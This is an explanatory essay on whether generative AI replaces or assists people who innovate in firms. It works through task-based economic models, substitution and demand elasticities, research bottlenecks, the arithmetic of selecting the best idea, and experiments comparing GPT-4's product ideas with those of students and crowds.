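# Does generative AI replace or assist the people who innovate in firms?

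## What it means to replace or assist people who innovate

Innovation in a firm is the work of bringing a new or improved product, service or process into use. Chemists, designers, engineers and market researchers do much of it, along with the managers who choose between their proposals. Since late 2022 these people have had a new kind of tool, generative AI. Pedota, Cicala and Basti, in *Human agents, generative AI, and innovation*, define it as a technique that uses patterns in its training data to produce content such as text, images or music in response to a user's request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known example. People disagree about whether these tools replace innovators or assist them, partly because "replace" can refer to one task, one person's job or a whole department. A firm may hand a task over to AI completely while the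 department grows.

### From a complaint to a product

Scholars divide the innovation process into stages differently. Roberts and Candi (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and innovation management*, use three: idea generation, development and commercialisation. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, distinguish between generating ideas, screening them, measuring what consumers want, and the period after launch when a product spreads and the firm learns from its reception. These differences matter less than the work people do within each stage.

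A firm that makes stain for wooden decks and wants a new product might start with customer comments. In an example from De Freitas and colleagues, a customer could not tell which parts of the deck already had stain on them and kept missing spots. An analyst has to turn each complaint or feature request into a need, in this case the need to see where the stain has already gone. Other needs never appear in comments, so researchers look for them by visiting people and watching them work around problems with the products they own.

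Then staff propose answers, which is ideation. They might suggest a stain that goes on blue and dries brown, or a brush that leaves a guide line. The average quality of the ideas matters little, because one exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of decent ones. The next stage is selection, in which a committee decides which proposals to pursue before anyone has built or sold the product. The committee rarely learns about its worst mistakes, because nobody sees the sales of a product the firm never made. Chemists then have to develop a dye that fades within the hour without making the stain less resistant to rain. Market researchers test the result on buyers and estimate what they would pay, which is hard because people form such preferences on the spot, based on the smell, the tin and whatever stands next to it on the shelf. After the launch, somebody reads the reviews, returns and support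 calls and decides what to change, though the managers who championed the blue stain have an incentive to interpret this feedback favorably.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call AI a substitute for a kind of labour if cheaper or better AI lowers demand for that labour, and a complement if it raises demand. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative prices change. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) give self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, as an example of a substitute, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable, as an example of a complement. Autopilots do much of what pilots once did by hand, so a machine can take over some of a worker's tasks without lowering demand for that kind of labour.

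Suppose an analyst at the stain firm spends 40 hours on each project, 24 sorting comments and 16 visiting customers (the numbers are invented), and a language model takes over the sorting. The model has fully replaced the analyst at that task. But each hour of the analyst's time now supports two and a half times as many projects, so it is worth more to the firm as long as there are projects to fill it. The effect on headcount depends on how many projects the firm runs. If it stays at ten a year, it needs 160 analyst hours instead of 400. It would have to run 25 to keep the same analysts busy, and more than 25 before it hired another. Whether it can depends on the chemists, who may now be the bottleneck, and on how many new stains people will buy. The firm might also spend the savings on chemists, in which case total headcount holds up while the analysts' share falls.

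Company data show a similar split. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied firms' use of AI from 2010 to 2023. They used the online résumés of employees who build AI applications to identify what each firm's applications do, then measured how closely those applications matched the tasks of each occupation, which they call exposure. Where a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure), the firm's job adverts afterwards showed about 2% less demand for the related skills. Adverts are an indirect sign of who does what, but the comparison is tight because it is between tasks within the same occupation, firm and year.

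The results for whole occupations were more mixed. One standard deviation more exposure, averaged over an occupation's tasks, cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. But occupations did better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, by about 7.5% for each standard deviation of concentration, which fits the idea that people shift their hours to work the software doesn't do. Firms that adopted AI also grew. Within a firm, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed, but once Hampole and colleagues accounted for the growth of adopting firms, the same occupations slightly increased their share of all employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations, where many innovators work, still lost nearly 2% of their share.

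Firms that buy AI may already be thriving and would have grown anyway. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had long recruited. Some of these universities later produced many more AI graduates than others, which made adoption cheaper for the firms that recruited there, for reasons that had little to do with the firms' own prospects. The effects on employment were still present under this method, and they were larger.

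### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a tool does a task in a person's place, while augmentation means that it helps a person who still does the task. Several economists have urged AI researchers to aim for augmentation, roughly because they see it as good for workers and automation as bad. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that this advice confuses what a tool does with what happens to the demand for people.

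Their argument uses a small model. A product needs two tasks in equal amounts, so output is whichever of the two is smaller, Y = min{y₁, y₂}. Anyone can do task 2 at one unit an hour. Only specialists can do task 1 at that rate, and everyone else is too slow at it for a firm to hire them. Each worker has two hours. For example, suppose there are three workers, one of them a specialist, and each could earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere. Before AI, the firm hires only the specialist, who spends an hour on each task, makes one unit and earns between 0.6 and 1. Then software becomes available that does task 1 for 0.4 a unit, though splitting the job between person and machine wastes a quarter of the output. All three workers can now spend both hours on task 2. Each makes 1.5 units, and after 0.6 for the software, 0.9 is left to pay the worker. The two generalists' pay rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the specialist's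 may fall from nearly 1 to 0.9, and total pay in the trade rises from at most 1 to 2.7. This is plain automation, and it raises demand for most of the workers. If the specialist were the only worker available, the same software would raise output from 1 unit to 1.5, but only 0.9 would be left after paying for it, less than the 1 made without it, so pay could fall.

In the stain firm, the specialist might be the analyst who can turn complaints into needs, and the generalists the sales staff who know the customers well but could never write a usable brief. Agrawal and colleagues' example is the taxi trade. London drivers spent three or four years memorising the street map, and navigation software removed that advantage. It also let millions of other people drive for hire. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people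 now drive for Uber alone. Computers and the internet had the opposite effect, because they mostly augmented people by giving them abilities that nobody had before. The gains went to the educated, while jobs in the middle of the pay scale shrank. Agrawal and colleagues offer these examples as proof that the pattern can occur. They leave open whether it will be the usual one with AI, and add that AI suppliers with enough market power could keep the gains for themselves.

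Pay and headcount can also move in opposite directions within one occupation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares the tasks of 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. Its leading example is two kinds of clerk who both lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost the easy part of their job and were left mostly with problem-solving. Their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from about $13 in 1980 to $18 in 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and weighing. Their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

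Autor and Thompson explain this by how many people qualify for a job. When a job demands more expertise, it pays better but fewer people qualify, and the reverse happens when it demands less. They concede that computers may instead have made each accounting clerk so productive that the demand for bookkeeping ran out. If AI sorts the stain firm's comments and leaves the interpretation to analysts, the analysts may end up better paid but fewer. If AI does the interpretation and leaves them the sorting, the firm may employ more of them at lower pay. Neither outcome is simply replacement or assistance, because pay and employment move in opposite directions.

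### The firm as a limited processor of information

Management theory has long explained why firms need help with innovation by pointing to people's limited attention, memory and time. The economist Herbert Simon called this condition bounded rationality and made it central to the study of organisations. According to Pedota and colleagues, firms cope by using rules of thumb, which lead them to search close to what they already know, and some firms fail as a result. A stain maker, for example, tries a new shade long before it tries a decking board that needs no stain. The same busy people also have to choose among the ideas that the search produces.

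If organisations are information-processing systems, it matters who or what does the processing. *Beyond Information-Processing Capacity* (2026) focuses on how a firm divides information-processing functions between people and technology and how that division shifts over time, whereas earlier work mostly examined how much faster technology made the whole system. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, finds a related gap in the theory of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to take in outside knowledge and use it. That theory assumed that only humans learn.

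Some of the old limits look easy for generative AI to relax, most clearly the limit on how much material people can read. A model can process every review of every deck stain on sale, and De Freitas and colleagues report that models trained on professional examples write need statements at least as well as professional analysts do, even for product categories new to them. Fixation, the habit of circling one's first idea, is less clear-cut. Telling people to think more variedly does almost nothing, whereas the right instructions to a model do make its ideas more varied. Without those instructions, though, the model produces typical ideas, and a person who reads them finds it harder to think of anything else. People will also tell a model things that they would not risk saying in a meeting, but hierarchy still affects which proposals a committee chooses. That choice may well get harder, since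 there are more proposals to read and all of them are fluently written.

De Freitas and colleagues doubt that AI can do much about needs that nobody has put into words. In 2006, for example, no phone buyer could have asked for swiping, and a preference that no one has expressed is missing from any body of text. They think larger models will not remove this limit. Their argument is strong for systems that learn from language, but weaker for a model that studies video of people staining their decks. De Freitas and colleagues also say that their division of labour between people and AI reflects current capabilities and is not permanent. Their doubts about managers who interpret bad news too favourably seem more durable, because better information does not change what those managers want to hear.

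Pedota and colleagues ask what is left for the person to do. They treat a language model as a mixture of many possible voices, such as a boat builder, a house painter or a chemist, any of which a prompt can bring out. Some voice in the mixture must be at least as likely as the whole mixture to produce a highly creative answer, because an average cannot exceed its highest member. From this they conclude that the valuable human skill becomes choosing and steering voices, which calls for fairly ordinary abilities such as judgement and knowledge of the context. The mathematics is sound, but it does not show how to find the best voice or that a human has to be the one to look for it.

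### Which AI, and what kind of study

Most AI in companies before 2022 was predictive, meaning it classified or forecast. A predictive model can use past launches to estimate which of forty concepts for a deck stain will sell. A generative model can write the forty concepts and the label text. Predictive tools therefore mainly affect people who judge and forecast, while generative tools also affect people who propose, draft, design and write code. Predictive systems usually needed specialists and company data, which is why Hampole and colleagues could trace them through résumés, whereas anyone with a browser can start using a chatbot without it appearing on a résumé.

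The date of a study's data matters as much as its publication date. Hampole and colleagues' measure of adoption ends in 2023 and largely leaves out generative AI. They expect the same forces to continue, but that is a forecast. Roberts and Candi surveyed 560 American innovation managers between November 2022 and March 2023 and found that their firms used AI on more than half of their innovation projects, more in development than in idea generation. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, in the survey's first month. The questionnaire also explained generative AI by mentioning generative adversarial networks, an older technique that trains two networks against each other, so managers who reported using generative AI may have meant something quite unlike a chatbot.

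Each kind of evidence also covers only some of the levels. Controlled experiments isolate a tool's effect on a task by assigning the tool at random, but more than 70% of those reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used simple, well-defined tasks. The productivity gains in these experiments, roughly 20 to 60%, are larger than the 15 to 30% typical of field experiments in working settings. Trials inside companies come closer to the worker's real job but seldom last long enough for a firm to change whom it hires. Logs and platform records capture what people did, including a fall of 20 to 50% in demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation on freelance sites, but they reveal little about the quality of the work or about anyone who is not on the platform. Surveys can cover time, motives and whole occupations, but they rely on what respondents remember and believe. A report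 from a single company or laboratory can establish that something is possible, usually in a case that the company chose to publicise. Measuring effects on headcount requires comparing firms, and the firms that adopt AI are not a random sample. Hampole and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were larger, more productive and better-paying than other firms.

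## Economic models of replacement and assistance

### Tasks and prices

Most current economic work on automation uses a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in a series of papers from 2018. The model divides production into tasks. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, the firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If a machine produces m units of a task per hour and costs μ an hour, and a worker produces H units for a wage of w, the machine takes the task when m/μ exceeds H/w. People and machines are therefore interchangeable within a task, but one task cannot substitute for another. For example, a car still needs brakes even if its chassis is perfectly welded.

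In this model, automation affects the demand for labour in two opposing ways. People lose the tasks that machines take over, which is the displacement effect. But production also becomes cheaper, so the firm sells more and needs more people for the tasks that machines don't do, which is the productivity effect. New tasks for people may also appear. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that, in American local labour markets, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, so the displacement effect was the larger one. Evidence on robots is a poor guide to design offices, though, because the tasks left for people are so different. Acemoglu has also warned of "so-so automation", in which a machine takes over a worker's task but is only slightly cheaper than the worker, so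 the cost of the product hardly falls and there is almost no productivity effect to make up for the loss.

### When cheaper AI lowers the demand for people

To find out which effect wins, economists use a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. Write X for the amount of AI a firm uses, L for its hours of labour, a for the weight of AI in production and s for the elasticity of substitution. Output is then

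Y = [a·X^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)·L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)).

Suppose the weights are equal and the firm uses ten units each of labour and AI, so output is also ten. Doubling the AI raises output to 13.3 if s is 0.5 and to 14.8 if s is 5. The gap widens as the firm adds more AI, because output cannot exceed 20 when s is 0.5 but has no ceiling when s is 5. When the elasticity s is below 1, some labour is essential however good the AI becomes.

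A firm that minimizes its costs uses L = Y·(1−a)^s·(c/w)^s hours of labour, where w is the wage and c is the cost of one unit of output. Cheaper AI lowers c, so each unit takes less labour, especially when s is large. But a lower price also increases sales. Let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price is proportional to cost, Y is proportional to c^(−e), so L is proportional to c^(s−e). Cheaper AI therefore lowers the demand for labour when s is greater than e and raises it when s is less than e.

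For small changes, the percentage change in the firm's demand for labour is the percentage fall in its costs multiplied by e minus s. If AI makes up a fifth of a firm's costs and its price drops by 10%, the firm's costs drop by 2%. If e is 2 and s is 0.5, the firm then wants about 3% more labour, and if the two values are swapped, it wants about 3% less. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) ties this rule to the Jevons paradox, the 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. The paradox applies to labour only if customers respond strongly to price and the work is hard to hand over to AI.

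Suppose a project at the stain firm needs 40 hours of ideation and 60 hours of testing, and a free AI tool cuts the ideation to 10 hours. More ideas can't make up for missing tests, so s is zero between the two stages. A project now costs 70 hours of pay instead of 100, and the number of projects grows by a factor of (100/70)^e.

| | Projects | Ideation hours | Testing hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
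| Before AI | 1 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Free AI, e = 0.5 | 1.20 | 12 | 72 | 84 |
| Free AI, e = 2 | 2.04 | 20 | 122 | 143 |
| AI that costs 28 hours' pay per project, e = 2 | 1.04 | 10 | 62 | 73 |

Testers gain and ideation specialists lose in every row. Ideation specialists' hours would return to 40 only if e were about 3.9. When AI is free, total hours rise only if e is above 1, because labour is then the project's only cost and total hours equal buyers' spending divided by the wage. The last row is a case of so-so automation, in which customers respond as strongly as in the row above but the tool costs nearly as much as it saves.

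The "customer" for an innovation project is often the firm's own management. If management gives a department a fixed budget, e is exactly 1, so the department's total hours stay at 100 and about 86 of them go to testing. A department that can't hire completes 1.43 times as many projects as before when ideation takes 10 hours, and at most 1.67 times as many even if ideation takes no time.

A tool that assists people can also reduce their hours. Suppose the AI instead helps the testers work twice as fast but does not speed up ideation. A project again takes 70 hours, but with e at 0.5 the testers' hours now fall from 60 to 36, while ideation hours rise from 40 to 48. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the general point that more efficient workers can end up with less work when the firm cannot expand its output in proportion.

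*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with a demand elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 with an elasticity of 4, and by 0.3 with an elasticity of 8. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in each case, so the share of work given to AI is a poor predictor of how much unemployment rises. Even at the lowest elasticity, more of the loss came from people whom firms never hired than from layoffs, and firms rehired most of the workers they had laid off.

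*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a version of the rule for a whole economy. More AI lowers the wage only when s is above about 3. This threshold follows from the rule, because 3 is roughly the elasticity of demand for the combined output of people and AI when the stock of other capital stays fixed. More AI lowers labour's share of income whenever s is above 1, so if s is between 1 and about 3, workers earn more than before but receive a smaller share of total income.

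There is no settled value of s, the elasticity of substitution, for AI and innovators. Published estimates for capital and labour in general disagree about whether it is above or below 1, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that an economy-wide figure would not show how easily one firm can replace its own staff with AI. The price elasticity of demand, e, is higher for a single firm than for its industry because a firm that cuts its price can take customers from rivals. The firm may well hire while its industry cuts jobs.

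### Bottlenecks and how long they last

The 60 hours of testing in the example are a bottleneck. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, that a laboratory funds from a fixed budget. Progress is an average of what the laboratory achieves on each task. In an ordinary average, a very good result on one task makes up for a poor one on another, but in a harmonic mean the weak results dominate. If two equally weighted tasks both start at 1 and one of them improves without limit, the harmonic mean stays below 2. Jones sets the kind of average with a parameter θ, which is 1 for the ordinary average and −1 for the harmonic mean. The elasticity of substitution is s = 1/(1−θ), which is 0.5 for the harmonic mean.

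About a third of research and development spending goes on things other than labour. If θ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, progress per dollar rises by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. If AI does only half of that non-labour work, and microscopes, buildings and materials account for the rest, the factor is 1.44. Widening the range of tasks that AI does makes more difference. If infinitely good AI does all the non-labour work and also a quarter of what human researchers now do, progress per dollar rises fourfold. If it takes over 90% of the researchers' work, the factor is 225.

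Jones's formula for dividing the budget also implies that demand for researchers can rise or fall depending on how AI progresses. When machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks come to cost almost nothing and the money goes to the people who do everything else. Labour's share of the budget rises from 67% towards 100%, which at unchanged wages means up to 50% more researchers. When machines take over more tasks without getting any better, labour's share falls. If they start with half of the tasks and then take half of the rest, it falls from 67% to 40%. Actual progress in AI brings both changes at once.

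The evidence that θ is low is suggestive but indirect. Jones relies mainly on a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found θ below zero in all of them and near −1 in the median field. But they estimated θ from differences between human researchers, and the value for machines might be different. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. He expects large differences between fields. AI could enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, while drug development and particle physics have to wait for experiments.

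A similar effect occurs inside a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the value of each task depends on the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe but can still spoil the dish by missing one. Suppose a designer has ten hours for a concept and its prototype, the quality of each is the number of hours spent on it divided by ten, and the value of the finished product is the two qualities multiplied together. Five hours on each gives a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An AI tool that writes the concept at a quality of 0.4 does worse than the designer's 0.5. But if the designer now spends all ten hours on the prototype, the value rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The tool has replaced the designer at one task and made the rest of the job more valuable.

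Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise as long as automation is partial. They also conclude that common indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task, overstate job losses when tasks are complements. Consistent with this, Hampole and colleagues found in company data that occupations did better when their exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Automating one task also changes what the firm gains from automating the next, so a firm may adopt nothing for years and then several tools together, even if the tools improve gradually. Workers lose this protection once AI can do every task, because no human work is left for automation to make more valuable.

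Even before that point, AI may take over tasks that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, which AI can take over in unbroken chains. For example, AI might draft the stain firm's product concept and write the questionnaire for buyers, while a person would write a better specification, the step in between. Using that person means briefing them, waiting for them and passing their work back to AI, so it may be cheaper for the firm to let AI do all three steps. Demirer and colleagues find that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The number of steps that AI can do therefore matters less than whether they are next to each other.

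Learning can delay automation. *Workflows and Automation* argues that doing one task makes a person better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, to stay good at those it can't. A chemist may run the routine dye tests by hand partly for this reason. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks adds little output, and automating the rest adds much more.

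Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, and Christopher Tonetti apply the same logic to the whole American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They set s, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 and call the scarce tasks "weak links". If tasks that account for a share v of spending become infinitely productive, output grows by a factor of (1/(1−v))^(s/(1−s)). Software is about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% if s were 0.5, and less at 0.3. With s at 0.3, infinitely productive AI for all thinking work that people do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would add a little under a fifth. They find that past gains came mostly from giving machines new tasks. If American business had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines it had, it would have lost 87% of its productivity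 growth up to 2023. They reconstructed the history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in which year, a step they call "heroic". Halving those automation rates weakens several of their results considerably.

How long human tasks stay scarce depends on the end of the process, and here Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities:

- People must always do some tasks, say 5% of them. Infinite automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6, after which growth slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, and almost all income goes to labour.
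- Machines can eventually do everything. Growth explodes and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.
- The human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, and capital's share of income settles at around 36%.

In projections based on the history of the private business sector, the three paths look identical for the next 75 years. If all machines instead improve as fast as computers have, projected growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and projected incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

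Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model automation that uses the data it produces. They find that even where machines end up doing everything, the share of tasks left to labour declines slowly in the long run, while growth explodes and wages stagnate. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on the past, so their slow path depends on AI spreading through tasks at the pace earlier machines did. None of these models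 includes a firm deciding what to invent.

### Which candidate to test

A firm looking for a new dye, drug or alloy has far more possible combinations than it can test. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl treat AI as a tool that predicts which candidates are worth testing. Suppose the stain firm has 1,000 possible dyes and ten of them work. Chemists who test them in random order need about 91 tests on average to find one that works. If AI ranks the dyes and one in ten of its top suggestions works, they need about ten.

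The effect on the chemists depends on how much a working dye is worth. If it is worth the cost of 200 tests, the firm would have searched for one anyway, and the AI removes almost nine-tenths of the testing work per dye. If it is worth the cost of only 50 tests, the firm would not have searched without the AI, so the AI creates new testing work. The elasticity of demand matters here too, because the AI makes some projects worthwhile that were not before.

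Physical processes often limit how fast innovations can be tested. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and chips, which need physical testing, with software, where AI can run through almost every stage thousands of times on a computer. Even so, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that human code review became the bottleneck once software firms adopted AI agents. In April 2026, Oettl described AI as a tool that augments people's judgement but does not fully replace it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in a chapter for a 2025 workshop on the economics of science, likewise stress scientists' expertise, since AI is strong at some research tasks and weak at others that look similar. Both assessments describe the AI systems of their time, and Oettl cites measurements in which AI's ability at software tasks was doubling about every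 four months.

Pedota and colleagues model how candidate ideas are generated, which is a separate problem from ranking them. They define the creativity of an answer as utility times learning, c = u·l, so an answer scores low if it is useful but familiar, or surprising but useless. They treat a language model as a mixture of voices, and a prompt changes the probability that each voice answers. For instance, suppose a house painter's voice answers 50% of the time and has a 2% chance of giving an excellent idea, a chemist's voice answers 30% of the time with a 5% chance, and a boat builder's voice answers 20% of the time with a 20% chance. An unsteered answer is then excellent 6.5% of the time. The chance of getting at least one excellent idea in ten answers is 49% without steering and 89% if the boat builder's voice gives all ten.

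Nobody knows in advance that the boat builder is the one to ask, so Pedota and colleagues recommend a loop. The person splits the problem into parts and tries a voice on each one. They judge the result, update their beliefs about which voice works, and try again. Finally, they combine the partial solutions. The idea comes from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of something that takes a lot of time or money to test. The loop approaches the best voice in the long run, but a product team may have time for only a few rounds. The gain from better ideas also depends on how well the person or program judges the answers.

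### The arithmetic of the best idea

The value of having many ideas lies in the best one, provided that somebody recognises it. If the true quality of ideas follows a bell curve and the firm picks the idea with the highest score, the expected quality of its choice is

m + r·d·E(n),

where m is the average quality of the ideas, d is their spread (the standard deviation), and r is the correlation between the judges' scores and true quality. E(n) is the average height of the best of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

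If a firm has 100 ideas whose quality averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.8, judges whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality will choose an idea worth 1.00 on average. Raising the correlation to 0.7 increases the expected value to 1.40, while keeping the same judges and generating ten times as many ideas increases it to only 1.30. The firm would need more than 2,500 ideas to match the better judges through volume alone. If it chose at random, the expected value would be zero no matter how many ideas it had.

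Extra ideas also take time to read. At six minutes each, judging 100 ideas takes ten hours and judging 1,000 takes a hundred. If tired or hurried judges become less accurate, falling from 0.5 to below 0.39, they make a worse choice from 1,000 ideas than they would have from 100. Generative AI that multiplies ideas therefore increases the demand for judging until AI can judge too, just as the demand for testers rose in the example with ideation and testing.

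AI can also raise the average quality of ideas but lower the value of the chosen one, if it makes the ideas more alike. Suppose it lifts the average idea by 0.2 but reduces the spread from 0.8 to 0.6. With 100 ideas and an accuracy of 0.5, the value of the chosen idea falls from 1.00 to 0.95. With an accuracy of 0.7 it falls further, from 1.40 to 1.25, because good judges benefit more from variety. The bell curve probably understates the value of volume in fields where a few ideas are worth thousands of times more than the rest. A narrower spread also does more damage in those fields.

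### Limits in the tool and limits in people

De Freitas and colleagues start from the causes of weak ideas and weak selection. They identify a human bottleneck at each stage of innovation, then examine how generative AI affects it when nobody intervenes and where a remedy has to act. When the bottleneck comes from volume, information or method, as with fixation, overloaded screening and the mass of customer reviews, they put the remedy in the AI system. When it comes from experience that nobody has written down, irrational buyers or incentives inside the firm, they leave the work with people for now and give AI at most a supporting role.

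Selection has several of these bottlenecks, and each lowers r in the formula above. Judges distrust unusual ideas, and polished AI-written text makes mediocre ones look better, so De Freitas and colleagues suggest rewriting all proposals in one style before anyone scores them. Overloaded judges fall back on habit, and a tool can help by identifying the entries that need careful reading. Committees also develop a shared taste that nobody states. A model trained on a committee's past decisions may average out one tired member's mistakes, but it copies the shared taste, and its judgments are harder to challenge than a colleague's. Training on sales instead avoids copying that taste, but only for products the firm launched.

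The sorting into technical and human limits is debatable in places. De Freitas and colleagues leave some consumer research to people because simulated consumers are too rational. In one implementation, the simulated consumers did not show the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of sticking with something because one has already paid for it. Better models could well correct this fault in the simulation, since psychologists have documented the habit at length. The manager who defends a product he championed is a harder case, since he can selectively quote even a neutral AI summary to support it.

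They also raise a problem that would grow with time. If AI generates the ideas, simulates the buyers and drafts the launch texts, junior staff lose the work through which their seniors learned to judge, and nobody notices until a truly new problem comes up. In the selection arithmetic, AI would raise the number of ideas now but lower r a decade later. This prediction about careers assumes that firms will still need human judges by then.

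People who expect fast progress reply that lists of work only humans can do have shrunk quickly, and the economics literature supports them. Older task models treated non-routine thinking as safe from automation because nobody could write down rules for it. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues now consider the distinction between routine and non-routine work insufficient, since AI learns implicit rules from examples. In August 2025, Pedota and colleagues listed mathematical computation and rigorous deduction among the weaknesses of generative AI and described MATH, a set of competition problems, as a challenging test. By September, Benjamin Jones wrote that the top models answered its hardest questions with high accuracy. None of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades is research. They include comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring a house and running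 a kindergarten class.

Newer lists of what people still contribute name higher-level tasks. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A tool that ranks dyes for a chemist already makes part of that decision. De Freitas and colleagues partly address this problem by asking managers to identify the cause of a bottleneck and then check whether a new AI capability removes it. This procedure can remain useful after any particular list is out of date. Under it, the human role is most secure where the bottleneck comes from incentives or from the question of who answers for the decision, and least secure where it comes from something AI merely does badly at present.

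## Experiments on generating ideas

The economic models assume that AI can produce ideas worth pursuing. Experiments test this by giving people and a language model the same brief and having judges score the ideas. In the best-known experiment, the AI's ideas scored higher on average than people's but were much more alike.

### Students against GPT-4

Fifty MBA students at an American university entered a contest in 2021 to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. Entries in such contests are a few sentences long. In one class, a student proposed a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds down for walking. In *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023) compared the students' ideas with ideas from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) published a longer version with many more tests, *AI and Its Impact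 on Creativity and Diversity*.

The researchers drew 200 student ideas at random from a pool of several hundred. GPT-4 supplied another 200, half from the same brief the students had and half from a prompt that also contained six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. College-age Americans recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific then rated how likely they would be to buy each product. About 20 people rated each idea on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", which the researchers converted to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

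The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% with the plain brief and 49.3% with the examples. The gap was wider among the highest-rated ideas, which matter more because a firm develops only its best ones. GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40.

GPT-4's advantage might have come from better sales copy. To check, Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all the student ideas in GPT-4's style and showed them to new raters. The scores rose by 0.9 points, which could be chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than 2.3 points. But MBA students at a selective school already pitch well, so GPT-4's style might help other people more. A separate panel rated each idea's novelty compared with other products they had seen. The students' ideas scored slightly higher, at 40.6% against about 36% for both sets of GPT-4 ideas. Nobody rated whether a company could make the products.

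A product would score about 49.3% for purchase intent if every rater answered "might or might not purchase", so that score doesn't mean that half the raters would buy it. The products didn't exist, and the raters had no money at stake. Terwiesch and colleagues defend the measure by citing earlier work by their co-author Karl Ulrich and another researcher, which found that average purchase intent in the target market was the best available indicator of an idea's later value. The measure is therefore a reasonable way to compare two sets of ideas, but a poor forecast of sales. The study also compared GPT-4 with students on a course, whereas a firm would want to know how it compares with the firm's own product developers.

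### A crowd against a steered model

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, set a harder task for older, more varied competitors. They ran an open contest for business ideas in the circular economy, meaning businesses that reuse materials, and drew 125 people from various industries and several countries. The researchers wrote prompts that steered GPT-4 to produce competing entries. Three hundred outside evaluators each scored 13 solutions from a pool of 234, of which 54 came from the crowd and 180 from GPT-4.

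The evaluators scored the solutions on novelty, environmental value, financial value, overall quality and "strategic viability", the measure closest to feasibility. In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 for each solution independently. In the other, they steered it by repeatedly asking for a solution unlike the ones it had already given, and this produced better solutions. The crowd's solutions scored higher than the steered model's on novelty, both on average and among the most novel entries, but lower on every other measure.

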